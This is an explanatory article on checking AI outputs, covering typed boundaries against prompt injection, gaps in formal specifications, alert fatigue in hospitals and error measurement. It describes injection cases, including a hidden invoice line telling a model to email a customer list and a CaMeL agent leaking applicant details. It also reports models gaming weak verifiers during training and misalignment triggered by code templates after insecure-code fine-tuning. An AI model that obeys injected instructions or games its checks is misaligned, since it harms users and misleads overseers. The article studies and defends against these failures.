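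| Trial run: does a test copy of the payment system accept the payment? | Last month's invoice, which the company has already paid | A faithful copy of a fraudulent invoice |

Real errors don't follow such a neat order, but the order of the checks matters. The first four need only the output and a few fixed rules. They are fast, but they accept any plausible set of numbers that adds up. The source check also needs the invoice, and the trial run needs a record of past payments. The company would need a record of what it ordered and received to catch the fraudulent invoice, because comparing the output with the invoice can't show that the invoice is false.

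Stricter rules also block correct outputs. A limit of £10,000 stops a genuine bill for £12,000, and a text search for "1200" fails if the supplier wrote "1.200,00". In Ray's calendar test, a two-hour limit would have caught the 180-minute meeting with Leo but also rejected every real three-hour meeting. Comparing the duration with the request would have been a better check.

The most reliable comparison is with a known right answer, which is usually available only in tests. A company paying a new invoice, for example, doesn't have one. The guide from UK AISI includes a test in which a model gives the red, green and blue values for a colour. The schema accepts any three whole numbers, so a red value of 900 would pass, although the maximum is 255. The test program would then mark the answer wrong because it compares it with the correct values.

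Hospitals have the same difficulty, which is partly why decision support could have stopped only about a third of the technology-related errors that Raban and colleagues studied.

### Typed boundaries against prompt injection

Type checks are poor at catching wrong values, but they can be very strong protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white text telling the model to email the customer list to a stranger. A model that both reads invoices and sends email may do it.

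*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work between two agents. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't take any important action, and the other acts without ever seeing the text. The reading agent may give the acting agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and items from a fixed list. It can send several values at once as an array, but Jacob and colleagues limit the array's length because an attacker could encode a message in a long series of numbers.

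In the invoice example, the reading agent would return the total and choose the supplier from an approved list. Ordinary code would then look up the supplier's bank account. The agent's output would have no field for the hidden instruction or a fraudster's account number.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this boundary:

| Agent | Successful attacks: without | Successful attacks: with | Tasks completed: without | Tasks completed: with |
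|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The zeros are more convincing than most results of this kind. Each test used one fixed attack, which is normally a weakness, but here a cleverly worded attack is no more likely to reach the acting agent than a crude one.

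How much performance drops depends on how well the task fits the permitted types. Meeting times fit easily into a list of slots, but people explain bugs in words, and the acting agent received little more than a category, file names and line numbers. It fixed about a third fewer bugs. The shopping result is less informative because the acting agent may not have needed the product reviews, each of which the reading agent reduced to two scores out of ten. The researchers had added the reviews to an existing test that scores whether the agent buys what the user asked for.

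A type check still accepts a false value of the right type. Fake reviews can earn a product high scores, and a dishonest supplier can bill £9,000 for £900 of paper. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent such deception. The check does limit an attacker to valid but wrong values, which is usually much less dangerous than letting them control the agent.

In CaMeL, a related defence that doesn't restrict the types, a planning model writes a short program from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted data. The data then passes through the program as variables the planner never sees. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a gap when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent pasted text from a database into its request to another. The second agent treated an instruction hidden in that text as part of the request and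 emailed job applicants' details to an outside address. Sending the request and the data in separate fields closed the gap.

Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with both CaMeL and separate fields. Most of the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack in the test succeeded on GPT-5.5, even with no defence, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might.

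Usefulness fell more than in two of Jacob and colleagues' three cases. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separate fields lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Completion rates fell mainly because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add steps that turned out to be necessary.

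Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program continued without raising an error. If the agent had to report which equipment and dates its data covered, ordinary code could compare them with the request.

### What a formal proof leaves open

The strongest automatic check is a formal proof. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof that a statement, written in a precise mathematical language, is true. Tools such as Dafny and Verus do this for programs, checking the code against a specification that defines the valid inputs and what must be true of the output. The proof covers every valid input, including cases nobody thought to test.

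A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can skip the proof and read only the statement, which makes oversight much easier. But the checker can't confirm that the statement matches what its author meant.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a specification that was supposed to require a program to sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and a number to be in the result exactly when it is in the original list and appears once in the result. A language model wrote a program that always returns an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. For an empty result, both halves of the second condition are false for every number, so the condition holds even though the program keeps none of the numbers.

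In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn 581 programming-contest problems into formal specifications. They then tested whether each specification accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. The tests included cases that contestants had devised to break one another's programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. These models are no longer the strongest available, and each had a budget of only $2.50 per problem.

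Many of the failures were visible, such as specifications that didn't compile. The worrying specifications accepted all the valid examples but also accepted something they should have rejected. Going by the published scores, this happened on 4.6% of problems for Gemini, 7.6% for Opus and 18.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Asking a model to review the specifications helped only partly. GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications it had written itself.

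Difficulty with the underlying problem doesn't explain most of these errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a working program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

A program can also pass verification when there is almost nothing to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple coding tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any condition on the result, and only 1.9% tied that condition to a separately defined requirement. For most of the programs with no condition on the result, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would eventually stop.

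The earlier method didn't require such conditions, and a program without one may work perfectly well. But because only 1.9% of the programs had one, "99.1% verified" is very little evidence of whether the programs do their job.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a defined requirement. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% failed them on another. Weak requirements are the most likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust may also have contributed.

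### Translations that correct the mistake

Some developers use Lean to check a model's reasoning. A second model translates each step into a formal statement, and a prover tries to prove it. This works only if the translation of a false step is also false.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered 12,784 reasoning steps to make them false and gave the original and altered versions to eight translation systems. One step started from 3^x = 5 and reached 45, which they changed to 51. Kimina, a specialised translator, correctly allowed x to be any real number in the original version but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong answer became provable.

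All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best of the four at translating correct steps, but it generally made this error most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made it much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators to produce provable statements taught them to repair mistakes in the steps they translate.

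*LeanSide* (2026) found the same asymmetry in students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the translation wouldn't compile. The system retried until the translation compiled, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake. In Barali and Paudel's study, retries similarly turned honest lists into padded ones.

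*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a mistranslated theorem in a shared library can cause trouble for later proofs that rely on it.

### Testing the specification

A filter for obviously empty specifications would help only a little. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 115 failures from a model trained to write Dafny specifications. Only four were trivial, such as a condition that was just "true". Sixty were too weak, and these are harder to spot because they still constrain the result.

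A better method is to run the specification on examples, including wrong ones it should reject. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes programs that Dafny verified even though test cases later revealed that their specifications were too weak. For the sorting program, one example would have been enough, since the specification should reject an empty output for the input 3, 1, 3.

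It also seems wise to write the specification before the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied cases in which a generated specification let faulty code pass. In most of them, the faulty code had misled the model. In one group of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that reflected the code's mistakes and 12 that were merely too weak to rule them out.

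### Warnings that people dismiss

Some checks only warn a person, who then decides what to do. Hospitals have used such warnings extensively, with mostly discouraging results. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, going ahead with the order despite the warning.

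At two Saudi hospitals, clinical decision support software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 37.7% nobody recorded a reason.

Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, all from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of problems such as dangerously low blood pressure. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

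Doctors don't seem to override alerts completely at random. In the emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, they overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill.

When errors are rare, even a good check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, and a check flags every wrong invoice along with 5% of the correct ones. A reviewer would see about 51 flags per 1,000 invoices, and 50 of them would be false alarms. After a few weeks, most people would start clicking past the flags.

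Making a check less sensitive can backfire. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which people used automated warnings to detect problems. When the warnings caught fewer than about 70% of the problems, people did worse than with no warnings. That threshold is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval of 56% to 84%.

People may also trust a check too much when it reports no problems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. Developers mostly like it, but some have started to treat its approval as proof that the code is safe.

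### Models that learn to pass the check

Checks can also lose their value when developers train a model on them. Much current training rewards a model whenever a program accepts its answer. If the program accepts some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce those.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of trains, some of which were going east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak checker tested only whether the rule sorted those trains correctly. A model could therefore pass without finding a general rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

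A stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names doesn't.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. For the model trained with the weak checker, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250 of 500. After that, the weak checker's score kept climbing while the strict checker's levelled off, and by the end the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the model trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

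Because the two runs differed only in the checker, the result is good evidence that the weak checker caused the cheating, though it covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in another experiment, where a model's reward rose while its answers became less correct.

Finished models take the shortcut too. On 1,000 of these puzzles, GPT-5 Nano took it 368 times and the larger GPT-5 only 4 times. Some answers made the list of names look like a rule, so a person skimming them might also have been fooled. GPT-4o and several other models that probably had no training of this kind never used the shortcut, but they also solved far fewer of the hard puzzles than GPT-5.

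A format check would be especially easy to exploit in this way, since a model can satisfy it without getting any of the content right. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends running many test outputs through the checker before training begins to see which bad ones it accepts. The paper includes checkers for JSON tool calls. For the invoice model, a developer could submit last month's amounts, a total of 1320 and an empty form, and fix the checker if any of them earned a reward.

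## Comparing formats before use

A developer can find a checker's weaknesses by feeding it bad outputs before relying on it. The developer can test a whole format in a similar way. The model answers the same items in free text and in the constrained format, and graders compare the two answers to each item.

Suppose the software company with the support-ticket form has 1,000 old tickets, and its staff have agreed on the right category, urgency and refund status for each. The company wants to know whether the form would be safer than the short written summaries its team reads now.

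### Grading each answer

An answer is correct if its content is right and the recipient can use it. A wrong answer is visibly wrong if the recipient could reject it without reading the customer's message, for instance because it never mentions urgency. Otherwise, it is subtly wrong.

Borderline cases, such as an answer with the right values inside a code fence, need a rule before grading starts. The grade should depend on whether the company's own software can read the answer.

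A format check can find most of the types of failure that *The Structured Output Benchmark* lists, but it cannot find wrong values or missing fields that the schema made optional. Finding those requires comparing the output with the agreed answers.

Automatic grading of content can also go wrong. Chavan rightly scored structure and content separately, but compared values after removing punctuation, including full stops. Under that rule, 5.0 mg and 50 mg in a prescription would count as the same dose.

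### A table of moves

With both grades for every ticket, the company can count how many tickets moved from each grade to each other grade. These counts are invented:

| Free text | Form: correct | Form: visibly wrong | Form: subtly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 0 | 15 | 870 |
| Visibly wrong | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Subtly wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 940 | 0 | 60 | 1,000 |

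The form removed 85 errors, 70 visible and 15 subtle. It converted 30 visible errors into subtle ones, and it introduced 15 new subtle errors on tickets the model had handled correctly in free text.

The totals alone could not have shown this, because very different moves can produce them. In both versions below, visible errors fall from 100 to 0 and subtle errors rise from 30 to 60:

| Move from free text to form | First version | Second version |
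|---|---|---|
| Visible error to correct | 70 | 98 |
| Subtle error to correct | 15 | 2 |
| Visible error to subtle error | 30 | 2 |
| Correct to subtle error | 15 | 30 |
| Subtle error in both | 15 | 28 |
| Correct in both | 855 | 840 |

The two versions call for different repairs. In the first, most of the added subtle errors are on tickets where the free-text answer had already failed visibly. The model probably didn't know the answer, and an escape value might make the failure visible again. In the second, the model had the right answer but it came out wrong in the form, so the company should look for a field that the model or the decoder handles badly. Ray's calendar test is a real case of the second version. Every entry was valid in both formats, so none of the extra errors could have replaced a visible one.

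Some tickets would change grade even if the format stayed the same. Verma found that switching only the attention backend, the code for one of a model's main calculations, altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers. Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's score on school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs for running it. The company should therefore use the same software for both formats if it can. It should also run the free-text version twice and make a table of moves for those two runs. If 12 correct answers become subtly wrong between identical runs, 15 new errors under the form are no cause for concern.

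### When fewer errors cost more

The form cuts total errors from 130 to 60 per 1,000 tickets, but whether it saves the team time depends on how long each kind of error takes to deal with. Suppose a visible error takes 2 minutes and a subtle one takes 10. Per 1,000 tickets, the team then spends 500 minutes on errors with free text (100 × 2 + 30 × 10) and 600 with the form (60 × 10). If a subtle error takes only 4 minutes, the team spends 320 minutes with free text and 240 with the form.

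The break-even point is a simple ratio:

```
fall in visible errors / rise in subtle errors = 100 / 30 ≈ 3.3
```

The form does more harm than good once a subtle error is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a visible one. In many AI systems the ratio will be far higher, because a program can often fix a visible error by retrying, while a subtle one may cause a refund to go to the wrong person before anybody notices.

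Visible errors can be serious too, though. On the Sydney wards, incomplete and unclear orders accounted for many of the serious errors. It is better to estimate how serious errors are from what happened to each ticket than to give all visible errors one weight and all subtle ones another. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of the form, such as the time staff save by not reading summaries.

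The break-even ratio is uncertain because the error counts used to calculate it are uncertain. In the first version of the table, a 95% confidence interval for the rise in subtle errors runs from about 15 to 45 per 1,000 tickets. If the fall of 100 visible errors is taken as exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.2 to 6.7. A company that thinks a subtle error costs 20 times as much as a visible one can still reject the form, but a company that puts the figure at 4 needs more data because 4 falls within that range.

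### How many items to test

Subtle errors are rare, so a small trial will probably miss a change in their rate. On 50 tickets, the company would expect one or two subtle errors in free text and three in the form, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

Suppose the company gives one group of tickets to the free-text version and a different group to the form. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% if the rise is real (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for the size of each group is:

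```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.03)²
  ≈ 745
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance. The company would need about 1,490 tickets in total.

Giving the same tickets to both versions usually takes fewer. Some tickets are confusing in any format, and with separate groups, one group may get more of them by luck. Pairing removes that source of variation. Only the tickets where exactly one format produced a subtle error say anything about the difference. If d is their share of all tickets, the formula becomes:

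```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03²
```

In the first version of the table, d is 6.0%, because 45 tickets were subtly wrong only in the form and 15 only in free text. The company would need about 515 tickets, each answered twice. In the second version, d is 3.4% and about 290 tickets would be enough. If subtle errors in the two formats were unrelated, the company would again need about 745 tickets, but it could use the same 745 for both formats.

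Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied an equivalent formula to 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The paired calculation typically required less than half as many questions as the unpaired one (the median ratio of unpaired to paired was 2.15). Kotawala also warns that several popular sample-size calculators make it tempting to take their answer for separate groups and scale it down for pairing, which can give half the number of questions needed.

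All these formulas assume the items are independent. If 300 of the 1,000 tickets come from one service outage, those 300 are nearly identical. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of unresolved comparisons among nine neighbouring pairs in another ranking rose from four to six. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that also covers asking each question several times, which is useful when the model's answers vary from run to run.

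### Room to reason

Length limits can distort a comparison of formats. When Verma raised Qwen3-8B's limit from 8 tokens to 1,024, the model's score on school mathematics rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. Evaluators should therefore report how many answers in each format hit the limit, and raise the limit until almost none do.

The amount of reasoning matters as well as the limit. In some of their tests, Nguyen and colleagues controlled for this by reusing the same written reasoning in both conditions, so that only the final answer could differ. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), which tested nine models on labelling terms in medical text, also reused free reasoning before constraining the answer. But that condition had up to 900 extra tokens, so the paper treats it only as a supplementary check.

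A matched comparison, in which both formats allow equal reasoning, isolates the effect of the format. But if the company is planning a form with no reasoning field, this comparison won't show whether the new system will be better than the old one. The company should then test that form as well, and use the matched comparison to work out where any loss comes from.

### Items with no answer, and lists in another order

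Most ordinary tickets have answers, so they won't show what the model does when information is missing. The company can copy some tickets, delete the decisive detail and include both versions, much as Usman compared results with and without call transcripts. When the detail has been removed, "insufficient evidence" is correct and a definite value is subtly wrong. When the ticket is complete, "insufficient evidence" counts as visibly wrong because the refusal is needless.

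Tickets that lack information should have a separate table of moves. If half the test tickets lack information but only 5% of real ones do, a combined table would make invented values look ten times as common as they are in real use.

The options in a closed list need shuffling to check for position bias. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reran 60 cases with the four possible levels of medical urgency listed in all 23 other orders. It recorded both the letter the model chose and the advice attached to it, to separate a position bias from a preference for certain advice, such as "see a doctor in 24–48 hours". The shuffles ruled out a simple position bias as the explanation for the format effect.

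In the same study, the more accurate format depended on the model's size. When patients' problems were described in everyday language, Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 points more accurate in free text than in multiple choice, while the larger Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate in free text. A company that moves to a larger model can't assume its old comparison still holds.

### Graders who create errors

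Fair grading is the hardest part of comparing formats, because the grader has to turn prose into a value before comparing it with the right answer. Verma scored the same set of answers with three automatic rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule.

The problem is worse when the answer is advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in a multiple-choice test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave 60 of that study's cases to six leading models, varying both the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

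| Wording of the case | Correct in prose | Correct as a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | 78.7% | 84.4% |

Based on grades from one of the two AI judges of the prose, the letter was right and the prose wrong 68 times for the patient's messages, and the reverse happened 22 times. The letter format looks clearly better.

But the prose answers to the four clearest emergencies suggest a different explanation. The judges marked 50.0% of them as not urgent enough, compared with 20.8% when the same messages required a letter as the answer. In one case, the symptoms suggested a dangerous complication of diabetes. The models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judges had to give this plan one of four letters, and they often chose the letter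 for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In a table of moves, such answers would appear as subtle errors that the letter format had corrected. A clinician reviewed two of these prose answers and rated both safe and appropriate.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. The form can also produce lower scores than prose. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but both gave the right advice in prose all 25 times. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

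Hiding the format from the graders would remove one source of bias. For the support tickets, one person could copy the values from each summary into a plain list, and ordinary code could lay out the form's answers in the same way. A second person would then grade both lists without knowing which format each came from. The list must have room for conditional answers, such as "urgent if the customer is still locked out", or copying will introduce the same errors the judges did. Someone should also check a sample of the copied values against the original summaries.

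Even then, experts may disagree about the right answer. The clinician gave personal judgements on 15 disputed triage answers, and only six of those judgements fell within the benchmark's accepted range. Staff at the software company would benefit from settling such disputes before they see any of the model's answers.

### Testing in the format people will use

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found cases where it would have been a serious mistake to test a model's safety only in ordinary chat and test only its accuracy in the constrained format. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of helpful chat and code with undisclosed security holes. Earlier work had shown that training on such code alone can make a model give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

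Models trained on the mixture rarely gave misaligned answers to plain questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the rate was below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The team then asked the same questions but told the models to fill in a code template, with the answer written as text inside a Python program. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

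The template probably had this effect because it resembled the coding tasks in the bad training data. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour greatly reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the template, to 0.41%, but this was still about ten times its rate without the template. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this test.

The researchers put the bad examples in deliberately and knew which cue to try, so the experiment doesn't suggest that JSON makes an ordinary model malicious. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own old data may not know what the data contains, and a clean result in chat would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it fills in a form. A topic could also work as a cue, since models trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave some bad answers to questions about fishing.

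Models without such training also react to incidental features of a prompt. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for prompts that trigger the wrong kind of behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied no and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 responded to a few everyday "if" sentences about the weather with code. Because the program searched for failures, these examples don't show how common such failures are.

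Other evidence suggests that the format can matter very little. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, asked eight models to decide loan applications, emergency priorities and grade appeals using explicit rules. In one case, the applicant's credit score was 672 and the rule required 680. The prompt included either an emotional story about hardship or an irrelevant passage of similar length, and neither should have changed the decision. The emotional story lowered the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points when the models answered in JSON and by 0.8 when they answered in prose.

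The result is reassuring about the risk that a sad story sways the model, but it doesn't compare the accuracy of the two formats. The decisions also depended on clear thresholds, which leave less room for the format to matter than a judgement about urgency does. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the rise from 3% to 6% in the ticket example. However, Chun and Elkins could extract a decision from every prose answer but from only 96.0% of the JSON answers.

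The average shift can also be near zero when individual decisions change in both directions. In their main experiment, which used JSON throughout, Chun and Elkins compared 6,734 pairs of decisions with and without the emotional story. The decision changed in 194 pairs, 88 times from refusal to approval and 106 times from approval to refusal. Chun and Elkins attribute these changes to random variation in the models' answers, but even a random change matters to an applicant who is refused because of it.

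## Finding hidden errors once a format is in use

Once the company uses the support-ticket form on real messages, it no longer has agreed answers to compare with the model's. If a field is missing, the program stops and somebody fixes it, but a ticket the model wrongly marks as low urgency waits in the queue. The company may find out about the error if the customer complains. Hospitals have for years relied on similar reports from staff, which miss nearly every error.

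### What incident reports miss

The audit of 3,291 admissions in Sydney found 12,567 prescribing errors, some on paper and some on screen. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that staff had reported only about 1.2 in every 1,000 of these errors to the hospitals' incident systems.

Most of the errors were minor, but reporting was also rare for the 539 that were likely to harm a patient. Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, a summary of the study, gives the counts:

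| Errors likely to cause harm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the audit | 539 | 100% |
| Noticed by staff | 118 | 21.9% |
| Reported by staff | 7 | 1.3% |

Persuading staff to report everything they noticed would have added 111 reports. The other 421 errors would still have been missing, because there was no sign that anyone had noticed them. (Staff may have spotted some without writing it down.)

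Errors that hurt someone are more likely to be reported, but most still go unreported. In *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues found that of 40 prescribing errors that harmed a child at two Australian children's hospitals, staff noticed seven and reported four. Macquarie University's *Incident rates may be severely under reported* describes a similar pattern in six countries, where a review of 22,589 medical records found more than ten times as many harmful events as incident reports did.

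An organization can report more errors while making fewer. The Sydney hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate. If a software company gets more complaints after introducing a form, its staff may just be paying closer attention, so the company can't assume the form made things worse.

Incident reports also over-represent visible errors. Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011), in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, read 485 medication incident reports from an English hospital and linked 73 of them to the way people used the prescribing software. Half of the 73 were about a missing electronic signature, which a nurse should enter to show that a dose has been given. The next nurse on duty can see that a signature is missing, but has no similar sign that someone picked the wrong drug from a menu. That mistake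 was one of many kinds that together accounted for only 23 reports.

Staff are still a good source on which kinds of error exist. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* found that interviews with hospital staff identified the same types of error as a much more expensive review of records. The software company could ask its support team which errors tend to occur with the form, as long as it doesn't use the answers to estimate how often they occur.

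### Recreating the error

After finding a wrong order, a hospital needs to know how the error happened before it can decide what to fix. Suppose a doctor orders a fentanyl patch, a strong painkiller, at the wrong dose. If the doctor clicked on the wrong strength in a menu, the hospital should change the menu. But the doctor may instead have left a default strength unchanged, and then changing the menu wouldn't help.

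Raban and colleagues built the Technology-Related Error Mechanism classification to keep these two matters apart. It records what went wrong, such as a wrong dose, separately from how it happened. The "how" has six main categories:

- a fault in the system or its set-up
- opening the wrong patient's record
- selecting the wrong option
- entering something wrongly while building an order
- editing a ready-made order wrongly, or failing to edit it
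- misusing a way of working that didn't exist on paper

A seventh category covers a contributing factor, the use of two systems side by side, such as paper charts for some drugs and software for the rest.

Two pharmacists used the method on 1,696 prescribing errors at a children's hospital. They first checked the real record for signs of what the doctor had intended and whether the order came from a template. Then they placed the order again in a test copy of the software to see which options appeared next to the one the doctor chose, and what the software filled in if the doctor just pressed "enter". They attributed 526 of the errors to the technology, and 127 of those had more than one mechanism.

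Such judgements are only useful if different reviewers reach the same ones. The pharmacists separately reviewed a sample of 231 errors, and their agreement on whether the technology was responsible had a kappa of 0.79. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) Kappa for the mechanism was 0.80, but it covers only the 63 errors that both had already attributed to the technology, a restriction that probably left out some of the hardest cases.

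The pharmacists' disagreements show the value of checking the full record. In one case, a child's dose was wrong because the doctor had accurately copied an out-of-date weight from the emergency department's notes. One pharmacist took this for a mistake in filling in the form.

The method should work better for AI than for hospitals, because nobody can ask a doctor to make the same decision again with a different menu. A developer who has kept the original message, prompt, schema, settings and model version can rerun the request and change one thing at a time:

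| Change in the rerun | Likely cause if the error goes away |
|---|---|
| Give the model the customer's complete message | An earlier step cut the text |
| List the options in another order | Position bias |
| Add "cannot tell" to the list | No option fitted |
| Request the format without enforcing it | Constrained decoding |
| Switch off the code that fills in defaults | A default that nobody chose |

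A single rerun proves little, because a model's answers can vary by chance. If the model picks "low" in 85 of 100 reruns with the original order of options and in 20 of 100 with the order reversed, the order is clearly responsible. If the figures are 85 and 82, the developer should look for another cause. The developer also has to do the reruns before the provider retires or changes the model.

### Learning from quick corrections

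If a doctor orders a drug, cancels the order four minutes later, and then orders the same drug for somebody else, the original order was probably for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used this pattern to find errors automatically, in a measure called retract-and-reorder. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) defines the pattern as the same clinician placing an order, canceling it within 10 minutes, and placing it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

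To test the measure, researchers phoned clinicians who had just triggered it. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Some of the others were coincidences, such as a doctor cancelling a duplicate order just before ordering the same thing for another patient.

With this measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Voluntary reports to a national database had suggested an average of nine such errors per hospital per year (Adelman, 2022, *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*). Part of the gap arises because the measure counts mistakes that clinicians corrected within minutes, which few people would report.

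Having thousands of events made a proper trial possible. Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering system and followed about 900,000 ordering sessions. An alert to verify the patient's identity cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, while requiring clinicians to re-enter the patient's identification cut them by 40%. Nine reports per hospital per year would have been too few to detect the difference between the two.

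According to Spector and colleagues, the phone interviews traced 80.6% of the errors to interruptions and only 10.6% to doctors clicking on the name next to the right one. Focus groups and surveys had wrongly identified these misclicks as the cause. A later trial of 12.1 million orders tested a US government recommendation to let doctors open only one patient's record at a time, and found no reduction in wrong-patient orders.

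Adelman has since extended the method to orders that a doctor cancels within 30 minutes and re-enters for the same patient with one detail changed. Between 77% and 87% of the flagged events were real errors, depending on whether the doctor changed the dose, route or frequency. The false alarms often have a simple explanation. Spector and colleagues note that a change from 29 to 30 units of insulin may only reflect what was available, while a change from 3 to 30 probably corrects a mistake.

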